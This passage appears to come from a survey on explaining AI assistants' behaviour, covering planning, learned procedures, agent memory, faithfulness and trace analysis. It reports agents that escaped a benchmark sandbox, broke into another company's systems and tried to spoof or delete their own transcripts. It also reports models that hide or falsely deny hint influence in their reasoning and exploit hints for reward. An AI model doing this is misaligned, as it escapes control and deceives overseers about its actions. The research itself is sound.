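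It is harder to know what to tell the user when the planner doesn't find the forced plan. The user's suggestion may be impossible, or the planner may have missed a plan that exists. No algorithm can settle this for every problem, because planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general. Sarwar uses a second kind of program to try to prove that no plan exists within a fixed bound. If the proof succeeds, the assistant can report that. Otherwise it should say only that it found no plan, and preferably how long it looked. The same applies to simpler planners, since Krarup and colleagues did not prove that a plan was impossible in any of their 86 failures.

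The thesis uses model reconciliation to explain why a problem has no solution. The user believes the goal can be reached, but the planner's model contains restrictions she doesn't know about. For each possible route to the goal, the method finds a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold together. These sets are much like the minimal conflicts among wishes, except that they consist of facts about the system. Another method looks for waypoints that every route must pass through and checks whether the system can reach them. A driver, for example, would learn which junction can't be reached, which is more useful than hearing only that the destination can't. Sarwar evaluates these methods mainly by computing time and plan quality, so it is clearer what they can handle than how much they help users.

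### When the user's model is a guess

Model reconciliation needs M_H, which a planner can't observe directly. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the planner already had it, in the same format as its own model. In their tests, they made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the planner's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study with the same main title, acknowledges that people's models of a task are hard to acquire and that a system has to learn them.

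If the assistant guesses the user's model wrong, its explanation won't address why she disagrees with the plan. Suppose the laptop user knows the listing rule but is in no hurry, so a day of waiting costs her 10 instead of 50. In her model, A costs 1,010 and B costs 960. An assistant that assumes she doesn't know the rule will explain it to her, and she still won't understand why it chose A. Correcting her figure of 10 wouldn't help either, because she is the authority on how much waiting bothers her. The planner should change its figure of 50 instead.

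Forcing the foil doesn't have this weakness. Krarup and colleagues assume only that the user and the planner share a vocabulary, such as the names of actions and objects. When the patient user sees that the plan with B has 250 more in approval costs, she can object to the figure herself. But the system never gets any information about what she believed or whether she was persuaded.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, take a middle course. They work with a robot arm on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments, and estimate only as much of the user's model as her question reveals. If she asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, she evidently believes that it knows about such a cup, can see it and is able to pick it up. A language model matches her words to the robot's records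 and checks these beliefs:

- whether the robot's database contains that kind of object
- whether the robot can in fact do the action now, in which case there is no disagreement to explain
- whether the robot currently detects the object
- whether an unmet precondition blocks the action, or the robot never learned it

The explanation comes from the first check that accounts for the disagreement. This method works well for questions about what the robot can't do. It would not have helped the laptop user, who asked why one workable plan was better than another.

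### When the planner's model is wrong or learned

Model reconciliation brings the user's model closer to the planner's, which misleads the user if the planner's model is wrong. For example, if supplier B joined the company's list last week and nobody updated the assistant, B actually costs 950. Forced replanning will still report an extra 150, and model reconciliation will still give the listing rule, because both use the same outdated model.

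An explanation can at least expose such an error. A user who has seen the new list can object at once if she is told that B is slow because it is unlisted. She has less to object to if she is told only the figure of 150.

Besch and colleagues' system lets users object to the robot's explanations. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system changes its record. If the robot has failed to detect an object, it may first suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. Users can correct the robot's record of the current scene, but teaching it a new skill or kind of object often still requires an expert.

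A correction from the user can be wrong too. If she is wrong and the assistant marks B as listed on her word alone, it will order from B, and the purchasing department will send the order back. The assistant can easily check the list first, and it should record who supplied the new fact. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, go further and want robots to add explanations that people have confirmed to their own knowledge, so that they behave better after a failure has been explained.

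The assistant may also have learned parts of the model. If it inferred the five extra days from four past orders, the explanation should present them as an estimate. The 150 is then uncertain as well, and two quick approvals could make B the better choice.

Some agents have no planning model that a person could read or correct. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state. What it learns is called a policy and is often stored in a neural network. If the agent has learned a value for each action, it could report that ordering from A is worth −1,050 and ordering from B is worth −1,200. The difference is still 150, but it doesn't break down into prices and approval days, and there is no listing rule to tell the user.

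*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining these agents. One approach is to train the agent from the start with a policy that people can read, such as a set of rules or a decision tree. Another is to train a second, readable policy to imitate the original. The second policy could give the laptop user a rule about unlisted suppliers, but the rule would describe that policy rather than the assistant's own, so it would help her predict the assistant only where the two policies act alike.

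## What the assistant has learned and why its behaviour changed

In January, the assistant bought a laptop for $1,400 with one signature. In March, the user asks it to buy another for $2,300. The usual approver signs the form, and the assistant then sends it to the finance office for a second signature. The user has never seen the assistant do this, so she asks why.

ICEE has a correct answer. The second signature is a subgoal of the purchase she requested (relevance). When the step started, the form had its first signature and the price was over $2,000 (applicability). Finance hasn't signed yet (termination). She can check every part of this and still be puzzled, because she may have wanted to know something else:

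- Where did this step come from?
- What changed between January and March?
- Why did the assistant conclude that laptops over $2,000 need a second signature?

Suppose the January procedure didn't include the step, she demonstrated it herself on 12 February, and the assistant took the limit from a remark she made while demonstrating it. The justification contains none of this, because it covers only the procedure as it stands in March.

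McGuinness and colleagues planned for questions about where a procedure came from, and ICEE could answer them. But none of the three supports requires that information, and the team was still working on how to handle procedures that learning had extended or updated.

### Provenance of facts and procedures

The provenance of a fact is where it came from and what has been done to it since. The price of $2,300 might come from an e-mail that supplier B sent on Monday. One program copied the figure and another added tax. If the user doubts the price, she can check it against the e-mail.

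A procedure's provenance includes who wrote or taught it, when and how, and any later edits. It must also include what the learner added. On 12 February the assistant saw the user send one form to one person. A rule about all laptops over $2,000 goes beyond that demonstration, so she could watch a recording of it, find nothing wrong, and still have a faulty rule. "You taught me this" is therefore a poor explanation on its own, because it makes her responsible for a generalisation she may never have intended.

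### How CALO-era assistants learned procedures

#### Instruction

Blythe, in *Tailor*, describes a system for CALO that changes a stored procedure in response to a sentence or two from the user. His example is also a laptop purchase. CALO keeps requesting authorisation that the organisation doesn't require for cheap models, so the user types, "You don't need authorization when the cost is less than $2000." Tailor handles the sentence in five steps:

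1. It analyses how the stored procedures fit together, including what information each one uses.
2. It searches for a procedure to change and for a condition in CALO's own vocabulary that matches the sentence.
3. It checks whether the change would break another step and suggests repairs.
4. It shows the user the proposed change in English instead of code.
5. Once she agrees, it sends the new version to SPARK.

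Finding the right condition can involve guesswork. IKCAP's *Task learning by instruction in a procedural reasoning system*, a project page about Tailor, notes that the sentence doesn't specify which object's cost the user means. If she orders a $1,900 laptop with a $300 docking station, the order is below the limit on one reading and above it on another. When Tailor finds several readings, it lets her choose.

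By the time Tailor finishes a change, it has had good material for explaining it: the user's sentence, the interpretation she chose, both versions of the procedure and any repairs. An assistant that saved all this could say where a rule came from, what it replaced and why it takes the form it does. But Blythe describes how Tailor makes a change, not how to keep a history of changes. The new version can also affect tasks already under way, so a purchase may start under one version and finish under another. An assistant should therefore log the version used for each step, because a single entry for the whole purchase could be wrong.

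#### Demonstration with commentary

PLOW (Procedure Learning On the Web) learned tasks in a web browser from a single demonstration. The user talks while she works, because her clicks alone leave out too much. In *PLOW*, Allen, Chambers and colleagues (2007) give the example of a conditional step. If the user does B when A is true and C otherwise, a recording of one session contains only B or C, and it is extremely hard to work out from it that the choice depended on A. People often mention the condition as they work, so PLOW gets it from their commentary.

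The user's wording also shows how far to generalise. When a user demonstrates how to find hotels near "an address", PLOW treats the address as an input that will differ next time. If the user says "put hotels here" while typing the word "hotels", PLOW treats the word as a constant. It interprets "the zip code" as the zip code of whatever address the next user supplies.

*One-Shot Procedure Learning from Instruction and Observation* (Jung, Allen and colleagues, 2006) describes how PLOW stores each step as a rule with a precondition, a description based on the user's words, and the browser actions that carry it out. The module that builds the rule also returns an identifier for the step, any problems, and the assumptions it made to interpret the request. If the user says "undo that", PLOW uses the identifier to delete the rule. The assumptions would be particularly useful in an explanation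 because they are the part of the lesson the user didn't supply. The module passes them to another part of the program, though, so a later explanation could include them only if PLOW kept them.

Descriptions make the procedure more reliable as well as easier to explain. Jung and colleagues compared PLOW with a macro recorder that stored only the position of each link, such as the 23rd on the page. The recorder could have explained a click only by saying that the user had clicked the link in that position. After one demonstration of a book search, PLOW found the right page for 97.5% of 162 books on Amazon, compared with 61.3% for the recorder. For 155 books on the Barnes & Noble site, the figures were 96% and 36.4%.

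#### Demonstration alone and the integrated system

LAPDOG, another system from the PAL programme, learned from demonstrations without commentary. *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) explains that it replaces specific values with variables and turns repeated actions into loops. Its developers didn't design it to learn from one example, but users were generally unwilling to give more, so it uses fixed preferences to choose among possible generalisations. For example, it favours a recent source for a value over an older one. If the price that a user types into a form matches both today's quote and one from last week, LAPDOG links the form to today's quote. If she asks why, the true answer is that its developers built in that preference.

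SRI's integrated task learning system combined demonstration with instruction. Spaulding, Blythe and colleagues (2009), in *From Geek to Sleek*, put it into a military command-and-control system and found that having several ways to teach improved the user experience. They also drew lessons about helping users understand and edit long procedures. Haines, Gervasio and colleagues (2010), in *A World Wider than the Web*, describe support for editing procedures and displays that present them through templates end users can easily read. Such displays show what the assistant will do now, but not what it did earlier.

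When the US Army began using the technology in 2010, a gap in provenance seems to have made extra work. Units had their own tables of significant events, and a procedure demonstrated in one unit used that unit's table by default. The procedure recorded which table the author had used, but not whether the author wanted that particular table or whichever one was local. Myers and colleagues report that adapting complex procedures for another unit took deep knowledge of the author's intent and the unit's data, so human experts did it for the first deployment.

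#### Alternatives the learner rejected

*Scaffolding Instructions to Learn Procedures from Users* (Groth and Gil, 2009) describes TellMe, the system that comes closest to recording why a learner drew one lesson and not another. When instructions have gaps, TellMe forms several hypotheses about the procedure. It runs each one with placeholder objects ("some laptop" instead of a particular laptop) and drops any that reach an inconsistent state or need a task it can't find. It can then use the trace of these runs to compare and rank the remaining hypotheses. An assistant could use the same trace to tell a user which hypotheses it had ruled out and at which step each one failed.

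### A procedure before and after one demonstration

On 12 February, the user is buying a laptop for $2,600 and shows the assistant a step it doesn't know. Once the approver has signed, she e-mails the form to Maria Lopez and says, "It's over $2,000, so finance has to sign too." When Maria returns the form, the user sends the requisition to purchasing. The assistant changes its procedure as follows:

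| Step | January version | Version from 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| GetQuotes | Get three quotes from three sources | No change |
| GetApproval | Get the approver's signature | No change |
| GetFinanceSignature | Not in the procedure | If the price is over $2,000, send the form to Maria Lopez and wait for her signature |
| SendOrderToPurchasing | Can start once the approver has signed | Can start once the approver has signed and, if the price is over $2,000, Maria has too |

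The last row is easy to forget. Without the new precondition, the assistant could send the order while Maria still had the form.

To explain the change later, the assistant needs a record like this:

- **Source:** one demonstration by the user on 12 February
- **Observed:** she sent the signed form to Maria Lopez before she sent the requisition
- **Taken from her words:** the step depends on a limit of $2,000 and involves finance
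- **Assumed:** the limit applies to the price of the laptop and not to the whole order, and Maria always signs for finance
- **Replaced:** the January version

In March, the assistant could tell her: "I added this step on 12 February, when you showed me that laptops over $2,000 also need a signature from finance. Your January laptop cost $1,400. I'm assuming that Maria Lopez always signs for finance." She never said that Maria Lopez always signs, so this is the part most worth checking.

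### Telling a new lesson from a new case

An assistant can behave differently because it has learned something or because the case is different. To find out which, it can run both versions of the procedure on both purchases:

| Procedure | January's laptop ($1,400) | March's laptop ($2,300) |
|---|---|---|
| January version | One signature | One signature |
| March version | One signature | Two signatures |

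Only the March version with the March laptop requires a second signature, so the explanation has to include both the new rule and the higher price. If January's laptop had cost $2,500, the March version would have required two signatures for it too, and the new rule alone would explain the difference.

An explanation that mentions only the price would be true but misleading. If the assistant says that it needs a second signature because the laptop costs more than $2,000, the user may infer that it has always followed this rule. She may then assume that finance signed for an expensive laptop her colleague bought in January, although nobody asked finance to.

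This comparison resembles how Johnson's Debrief reran decisions, except that the assistant changes the procedure as well as the facts. It works only if the assistant keeps the facts of each past purchase and old versions of the procedure that it can still run.

### Correcting the lesson

A user who sees what the assistant has learned can correct it before it causes trouble. If the assistant tells her it assumes Maria always signs the form, she can reply that the form should go to whoever heads finance. Otherwise she may discover the assumption only when Maria changes jobs and a form sits in the wrong inbox.

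Correction is a central aim of interactive task learning, a research programme on teaching machines new tasks through natural interaction. *VAL* (2023) presents a system that uses GPT language models to interpret a teacher's instructions and asks clarifying questions. It follows the programme's principle that people should be able to understand and modify what a machine has learned.

People can also check what an assistant has learned by looking at the results. When a user teaches PLOW to read a list of hotels, she marks one hotel's name, and PLOW immediately fills a column with the text it identifies as the other hotels' names. If an entry is missing, she says "this is wrong" and gives another example. The laptop assistant could list last year's purchases that would have needed a finance signature under the new rule. The user might spot a mistake in that list more easily than in the rule.

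#### Evidence that explanations help

Independent evaluators tested PLOW with 16 people in August 2006. In one part of the test, participants had a working day to teach any of ten tasks that the developers had not seen, using any of four learning systems. Thirteen participants used PLOW at least once, and it produced 30 of the 55 resulting procedures. PLOW's procedures scored highest on average, but only 2.2 out of 4. Allen and colleagues attributed some of the difficulty to users being unable to confirm, while teaching, what the system had understood. This is plausible, but the evaluators didn't compare PLOW with a version that showed more clearly what it had learned.

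*Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Putnam, Riegel and Conati, 2020) summarises work by Kulesza and colleagues on a learned classifier that helps people organise their e-mail. Explanations of its predictions helped participants understand how it worked and so give feedback that improved the predictions. Kulesza and colleagues also found that people understood a music recommender better when its explanations were sound ("nothing but the truth") and complete ("the whole truth").

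Mistakes in sorting e-mail are relatively easy to correct, because messages arrive every day and the user soon sees whether they land in the right folder. A rule about expensive laptops, however, might apply only twice a year. By the time it goes wrong, the user may have forgotten the demonstration behind it, so the assistant should show her the rule when it learns it and again when it first uses it.

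ICEE uses one representation for both provenance and inference, which should also help designers use explanations to improve learning, as Glass set out to do in her 2011 thesis. If a user objects to a conclusion, the system can follow the links back to the example or assumption that produced it and correct that.

#### Who may correct it

A user who can see a mistake but not fix it may be more frustrated than before. In the Army's first release, ordinary users could run procedures from a library but could not change them or teach new ones. Myers and colleagues reserved those tasks for trained library builders, partly because most soldiers received informal training, which rarely taught them enough to foresee the consequences of a change. Ordinary users could still request changes, and received them within days or weeks rather than after the usual 18-month software cycle. Explanations are still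 useful in this case because they help soldiers work out what to ask for.

#### Robots that learn from explanations

Marfil and colleagues want robots to store the explanations that people confirm. Their review includes an architecture by Hanheide and colleagues with a suitable place for these explanations. It keeps the current state of the robot's surroundings in one layer, general knowledge about objects and actions in another, and possible causes of failure in a third. When an action fails, the robot can use the third layer to add possible causes to its model of that action.

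The review also cites work by Das and colleagues on explaining robot failures to non-experts. Explanations that included the context of the failure and the robot's past actions best helped people identify what had gone wrong and find a solution. This supports the idea that people can diagnose a robot's failure from a good explanation, but it doesn't show that the robot behaves better afterwards, which Marfil and colleagues present as a goal. A person may also confirm an explanation that is plausible but wrong, so the robot should record what she confirmed separately from what it has observed.

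### Lessons that LLM agents store as text

An LLM agent could save February's lesson as a note: "Laptops over $2,000 also need a signature from finance." The user can read, edit or delete the note without a special editor. If the harness keeps old copies of the notes, she can compare the January and March files to see what the agent added.

The notes don't show how the agent decides which of them to use. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, built a system called BEAM in which the model writes lessons after each task, each with a title, a summary and a reusable principle. A second, lightweight language model, the estimator, judges how useful each lesson is likely to be for the next task:

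1. The estimator reads the task and a lesson and outputs two numbers, α and β. These define a beta distribution, which represents both how likely the lesson is to help and how certain that estimate is.
2. BEAM draws a random value from each lesson's distribution and retrieves the lessons with the highest values.
3. The main model combines these lessons into an extra working note, then attempts the task with the lessons and the note.
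4. BEAM reruns the task without each lesson in turn and calculates the lesson's contribution, A = R − R′. R is 1 if the original attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and R′ is the same score without that lesson.
5. BEAM uses these results to train the estimator for later tasks.

The estimated chance that a lesson will help is α/(α + β). If α is 8 and β is 2, the estimate is 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If α is 80 and β is 20, the estimate is still 0.8, but the standard deviation is only 0.04. This lets BEAM distinguish a lesson with a long record of success from one whose success may have been luck.

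#### Changes that leave the text alone

A lesson's wording can stay the same while its estimated value changes. Suppose the estimator learns that the note about finance is useful for laptops but not for monitors. The agent will behave differently, but the user will find no difference between the old notes and the new ones, because the change is in the estimator's weights, which she can't read. The harness could log α and β for every decision, but the two numbers wouldn't explain why the estimator produced them.

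The random draw also means that the agent may retrieve a lesson on Monday and leave it out on Tuesday for an identical task, even if it has learned nothing in between. If the user asks what changed, the correct answer is that the draw came out differently. BEAM draws at random so that lessons with little evidence sometimes get tried, but a user who is waiting for a laptop might prefer that the agent not experiment on their request.

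Retrieving the lessons closest in meaning to the task would be easier to explain, but when Xu and colleagues used this method instead of the estimator, scores fell on all three benchmarks they checked. Full BEAM raised the average score across their five main benchmarks from 48.2% without memory to 53.4% for one model, and from 48.6% to 54.6% for another.

Other kinds of memory didn't always help. On programming tasks with the first model, the agent solved 31.1% without memory. It solved fewer with four of the five rival memory methods and the same share with the fifth. An agent that keeps adding lessons may therefore get worse at its job, which is another reason to let users see what it has stored.

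A program can check the answers in these benchmarks, but an office assistant seldom gets such a clear signal, and rerunning a purchase without one of its lessons could mean ordering a second laptop. Like Debrief's single deletions, the calculation can also undervalue duplicates, so two lessons with the same advice may both appear to contribute nothing. Even when the log shows that the agent retrieved a lesson, that lesson may not have caused the action.

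#### What stays in the model

BEAM doesn't alter the main model's weights, but those weights affect how the agent applies every lesson, such as whether it counts a tablet as a laptop or what it does if finance doesn't reply. If the provider replaces the model, the agent may treat the same note differently. A log of the notes alone wouldn't show that change, so the harness should also record which model it used. A habit that the model acquired in training may have no note to inspect.

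#### How a lesson loses its source

A stored lesson can lose its source as soon as the model writes it. BEAM filters out details specific to one task so that the lesson will help with others. A lesson such as "expensive purchases need approval from finance" might leave out the $2,600 laptop, the user's remark and Maria Lopez. But BEAM stores the lesson along with its context, so a link back to the task can remain at this stage.

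Merging notes makes it harder to keep track of where each lesson came from. Suppose an agent saves its combined working notes as new lessons and deletes the old ones. If the user later withdraws what she said about finance, the agent can't tell which lessons depend on it. Even if she deletes the original note, the agent may still send forms to Maria.

Sources also differ in authority. The agent might read "orders under $5,000 don't need approval" in a supplier's e-mail and save it as a lesson. If the agent doesn't record the source, that lesson looks the same as one from the user, and the agent may treat the supplier's claim as company policy.

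The remedy is to store each lesson's source separately from the text that the model rewrites. When the agent saves a lesson, the harness can record the date, the task, the person or document it came from, and the original words. When the agent merges lessons, the harness can link the result to all the originals and keep those in an archive. Ordinary code would write these records, so the user could find the February demonstration without relying on the model's account of where the rule came from.

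## Whether an explanation reports what produced the behaviour

Suppose an LLM agent compares three quotes, orders a laptop from supplier A and tells the user that A was the cheapest. A was the cheapest, and the order was the right one, but the agent would have ordered from A at any price because A's quote came first in the prompt.

A faithful explanation reports what produced the behaviour. The agent's decision was correct and its answer is plausible, meaning that a sensible person would believe it, but the answer is not faithful. The user discovers this next month, when B is $200 cheaper and the agent orders from A again.

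An explanation can also be faithful without having the other two qualities. An assistant that misread a price can faithfully report why it made a bad purchase, and "my developer listed this option first" is faithful but unlikely to impress anyone. Surveys that ask people to rank explanations, like those about the coffee agent, measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because respondents cannot see what caused the choice.

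Researchers have not settled on one measure of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work in which different measures gave different results on the same data. For an assistant, a practical test is whether it would have acted differently had its stated reason been false. The agent that orders from A at any price fails this test when it gives price as its reason.

### The argument for explaining from records

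ICEE builds its answers from SPARK's records. The case for working this way is simple:

1. The record contains what caused the action.
2. The explainer reads only the record.
3. The wording adds nothing to what the explainer read.
4. Therefore, the explanation reports what caused the action.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a record also contains many entries that did not cause the behaviour, such as the minute B's e-mail arrived. An explainer that reports only what is in the record could still pick the wrong entry. The argument works only if the record also marks which entries were causes, and marking them matters more than how much an agent logs.

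#### Procedures, and facts from learned components

SPARK's record links GetApproval to its precondition because the interpreter uses the same link to decide whether the step can start. The step would not have started with only two quotes, so an explanation that cites the three quotes is faithful about why SPARK chose the procedure.

This no longer holds when a learned component supplies the belief. Suppose a classifier sorts the assistant's incoming e-mail and labels a newsletter from supplier C as a quote. SPARK receives only the belief that C has sent a quote, and the assistant moves on to approval. ICEE can report that three suppliers have replied and, if the provenance is available, that the classifier identified the third reply. It can't report why the classifier took a newsletter for a quote, because SPARK never received that reason. Similarly, if a learned component ranks the suppliers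 or guesses the user's deadline, the explanation can be faithful about how SPARK used the result, but it can't cover how the component arrived at it.

#### Actions and observations without the choice

An LLM agent's log is in one way more complete than SPARK's. If the harness saves every full prompt, the model version and the settings, nearly everything that determined the next action is either in the log or in the network's weights. But the choice happens inside the network, and nothing marks which of the prompt's 20,000 words mattered. An explainer that writes that the agent sent the approval form because three quotes had arrived is therefore making its own inference about the cause.

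To test such a claim by experiment, much as Debrief did, a developer can delete the third quote from the prompt and run the model again to see whether it still sends the form. Each deletion requires another run, and the method shares Debrief's difficulty with two causes that are each sufficient, but it tests causation, which reading the log cannot do.

#### The explainer and its wording

A program that fills in templates can easily be limited to what is in the record. This is harder with a language model, because when it summarises a log, it also draws on what it learned in training about how offices buy laptops. If the log doesn't show why the form went to finance, the summary may give company policy as the reason. Templates can mislead too, since "I did X because Y" asserts a cause even if the record doesn't contain one.

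The agent must also be unable to alter the record. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts and a message board to work from. The agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful small-scale spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better attempts. An explainer that trusted those transcripts would have passed the edits on to the user.

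### Giving up fidelity on purpose

In the early 1990s, Michael Wick and William Thompson argued that a good explanation need not follow the program's reasoning at all. An expert system may reach its conclusion through a long chain of reasoning that no specialist would present. Their system, REX, took the conclusion and the main data and built a separate explanation from its own body of knowledge. They called this reconstructive explanation and compared it to how human experts justify a conclusion with a tidier argument than the one that led them to it. In their example, an expert system diagnoses a concrete dam under excessive load. REX builds a causal account in which eroding soil breaks the drainage pipes, water pressure builds up under the dam, and the dam slides. A designer could control how closely the account had to follow the expert system's reasoning.

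Reconstruction suits a user who wants to know whether the conclusion is right. An engineer at the dam needs reasons to believe that the soil has eroded, and a list of rules in the order they fired is a poor way to provide them. Reconstruction is much less suited to an assistant's user, who asks why the agent ordered from A partly to find out what it will do next time. A good argument for A doesn't tell her that. Reconstruction can also hide a fault, because if the program reached the right answer through a bad rule, an independent argument for the answer gives nobody a reason to look at the rule.

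When an LLM agent explains an action afterwards, its explanation may well be a reconstruction, like Wick and Thompson's. Unlike the agent, Wick and Thompson told people that their explanation was reconstructed.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This has the advantage over an explanation requested later that it can affect what the model does, because the model processes the text as it continues. The reasoning may still leave out things that affected the model, and researchers have tested whether it does.

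#### Planting a hint

The usual experiment introduces a possible cause of a model's answer and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would acknowledge it. When Chen and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

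Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. He used 498 questions, 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. There were six types of hint:

- sycophancy, where someone suggests an answer
- consistency with an earlier answer
- a visual pattern that marks one option
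- metadata that contains an answer
- a way to exploit the grader
- information that the model should not have or use

Each of the 12 models answered each of the 498 questions once without a hint and six times with one, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint.

The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Young had expected the lowest rates for metadata and grader hints, but they were for consistency (35.5%) and sycophancy (53.9%) hints. This is a concern for office assistants, because improper influences on them are likely to be of these two kinds. For instance, a user may mention that she has always liked supplier A, and the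 agent may then find other reasons to prefer A.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats the 59-point gap as a problem for monitoring and tests the hypothesis that when only one of the two texts mentions the hint, it is almost always the reasoning. Another possible explanation for the gap is that answers are short and leave out most of what the reasoning contains. The keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it. With either explanation, an assistant that shows the user its answer and keeps the reasoning in a log shows her the less informative text.

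Some models falsely deny an influence instead of just omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models demonstrably used hints in the question but wrote that they saw none.

These percentages are less exact than they look. In another study, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Differences between methods are too small to explain the gap between 40% and 90%, but they make the ranking of models with similar scores unreliable.

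The design can also misjudge reasoning in both directions. Any change to a prompt can alter a close decision, so some models may have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, in which case it was correct to leave the hint out of the reasoning. Reasoning that acknowledges the hint may also be wrong about everything else.

#### Why it is still worth reading

The best argument for taking written reasoning seriously is that some tasks, such as breaking into a company's systems, take many steps, and a model that works through them in writing has to put much of its plan where someone can read it. The hint experiments test written reasoning where it is least needed, because a model can easily use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the related point that reasoning can be highly informative to someone watching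 for dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't perfectly match the computation.

OpenAI's account of the July breach supports this. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight, but the judgement is about a long, real task rather than a quiz.

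Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. This could be good enough for a monitor looking for harm, but not for a user who wants to know why her assistant chose A, because most of what influences an ordinary purchase is harmless.

The argument also weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the reasoning that models do write may come too late to affect their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study of models' internals, which found that they sometimes settled on an answer early and then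 kept producing reasoning for show. Training can also widen the gap between what models write and what produces their behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Written reasoning is therefore a good place for the laptop user to look for a mistake. If the agent wrote that C charges $1,100 when C quoted $1,000, she has probably found the reason for a bad choice. But if the reasoning doesn't mention her fondness for A, she has learned little about whether that fondness affected the choice.

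### Explaining what the trace supports

An explainer can compare what an agent did with the evidence it had, even if we can't tell from the log why the agent made a choice. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn an agent's log into a structured report on this comparison, and then into a short narrative.

The method first splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. At each step of the trace, it records three things about each requirement, each of which is either "open" or "satisfied":

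- β, behaviour: whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met
- ε-int, internal evidence: whether something the agent itself produced supports the requirement, such as a written reflection or the input it gave to a tool
- ε-ext, external evidence: whether something that came back from the environment supports it, such as a tool's output

A "satisfied" entry must point to a specific place in the trace. A language model proposes the entries and their pointers, and ordinary code throws out any that point to the wrong kind of item or to nothing. The code then combines the three values into one of eight labels:

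| Acts as if met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

Behaviour and evidence agree in the top four rows and disagree in the bottom four. Finally, a language model writes the narrative from the report, with instructions to refer only to items in it.

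#### A small example

Suppose the user asks an LLM agent to find the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory among suppliers A, B and C, and to tell her the delivery time. The trace has four steps:

1. The agent searches A's catalogue, which returns a suitable laptop for $1,000.
2. It searches B's catalogue, which returns a laptop for $900 with delivery in three days. The page doesn't give the memory.
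3. It searches C's catalogue, which returns an error. The agent writes a note that C charges $1,100.
4. It recommends B's laptop as the cheapest with 16 GB, and adds that it could not find the delivery time.

The final answer shows which requirements the agent treated as met. Just before that answer, four of the requirements would have these labels:

| Requirement | Acts as if met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
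|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find A's price | Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Find C's price | Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| The chosen laptop has 16 GB | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| Find the delivery time | No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |

A user reading a narrative based on this would learn two things worth knowing before she pays: nothing in the trace shows how much memory B's laptop has, and B's page did give a delivery time.

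In the row for C, the agent seems to have made up the price, but the method counts the agent's own note as internal evidence and so classes this as agreement instead of a mismatch. That label is accurate if the user knows how to read it, but a narrative that reported only mismatches would leave out the price. An office assistant would be safer if it showed self-grounded facts about the outside world alongside the mismatches.

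The labels also describe what evidence existed, but do not show that the agent used it. A's price is externally grounded because the catalogue returned it, but the agent might have favoured B whatever the catalogue contained. The narrative can therefore be faithful to the trace without showing what produced the choice. Vineis and colleagues say that their method can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the log, and does not assess whether the agent's answer is correct.

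#### How well it worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. Three agents each attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and two of them also attempted 100 each from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They compared the method with two baselines. In one, a language model filled in the whole report in a single attempt, and the usual narrator then put it into words. In the other, a language model explained the trace directly. All versions used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

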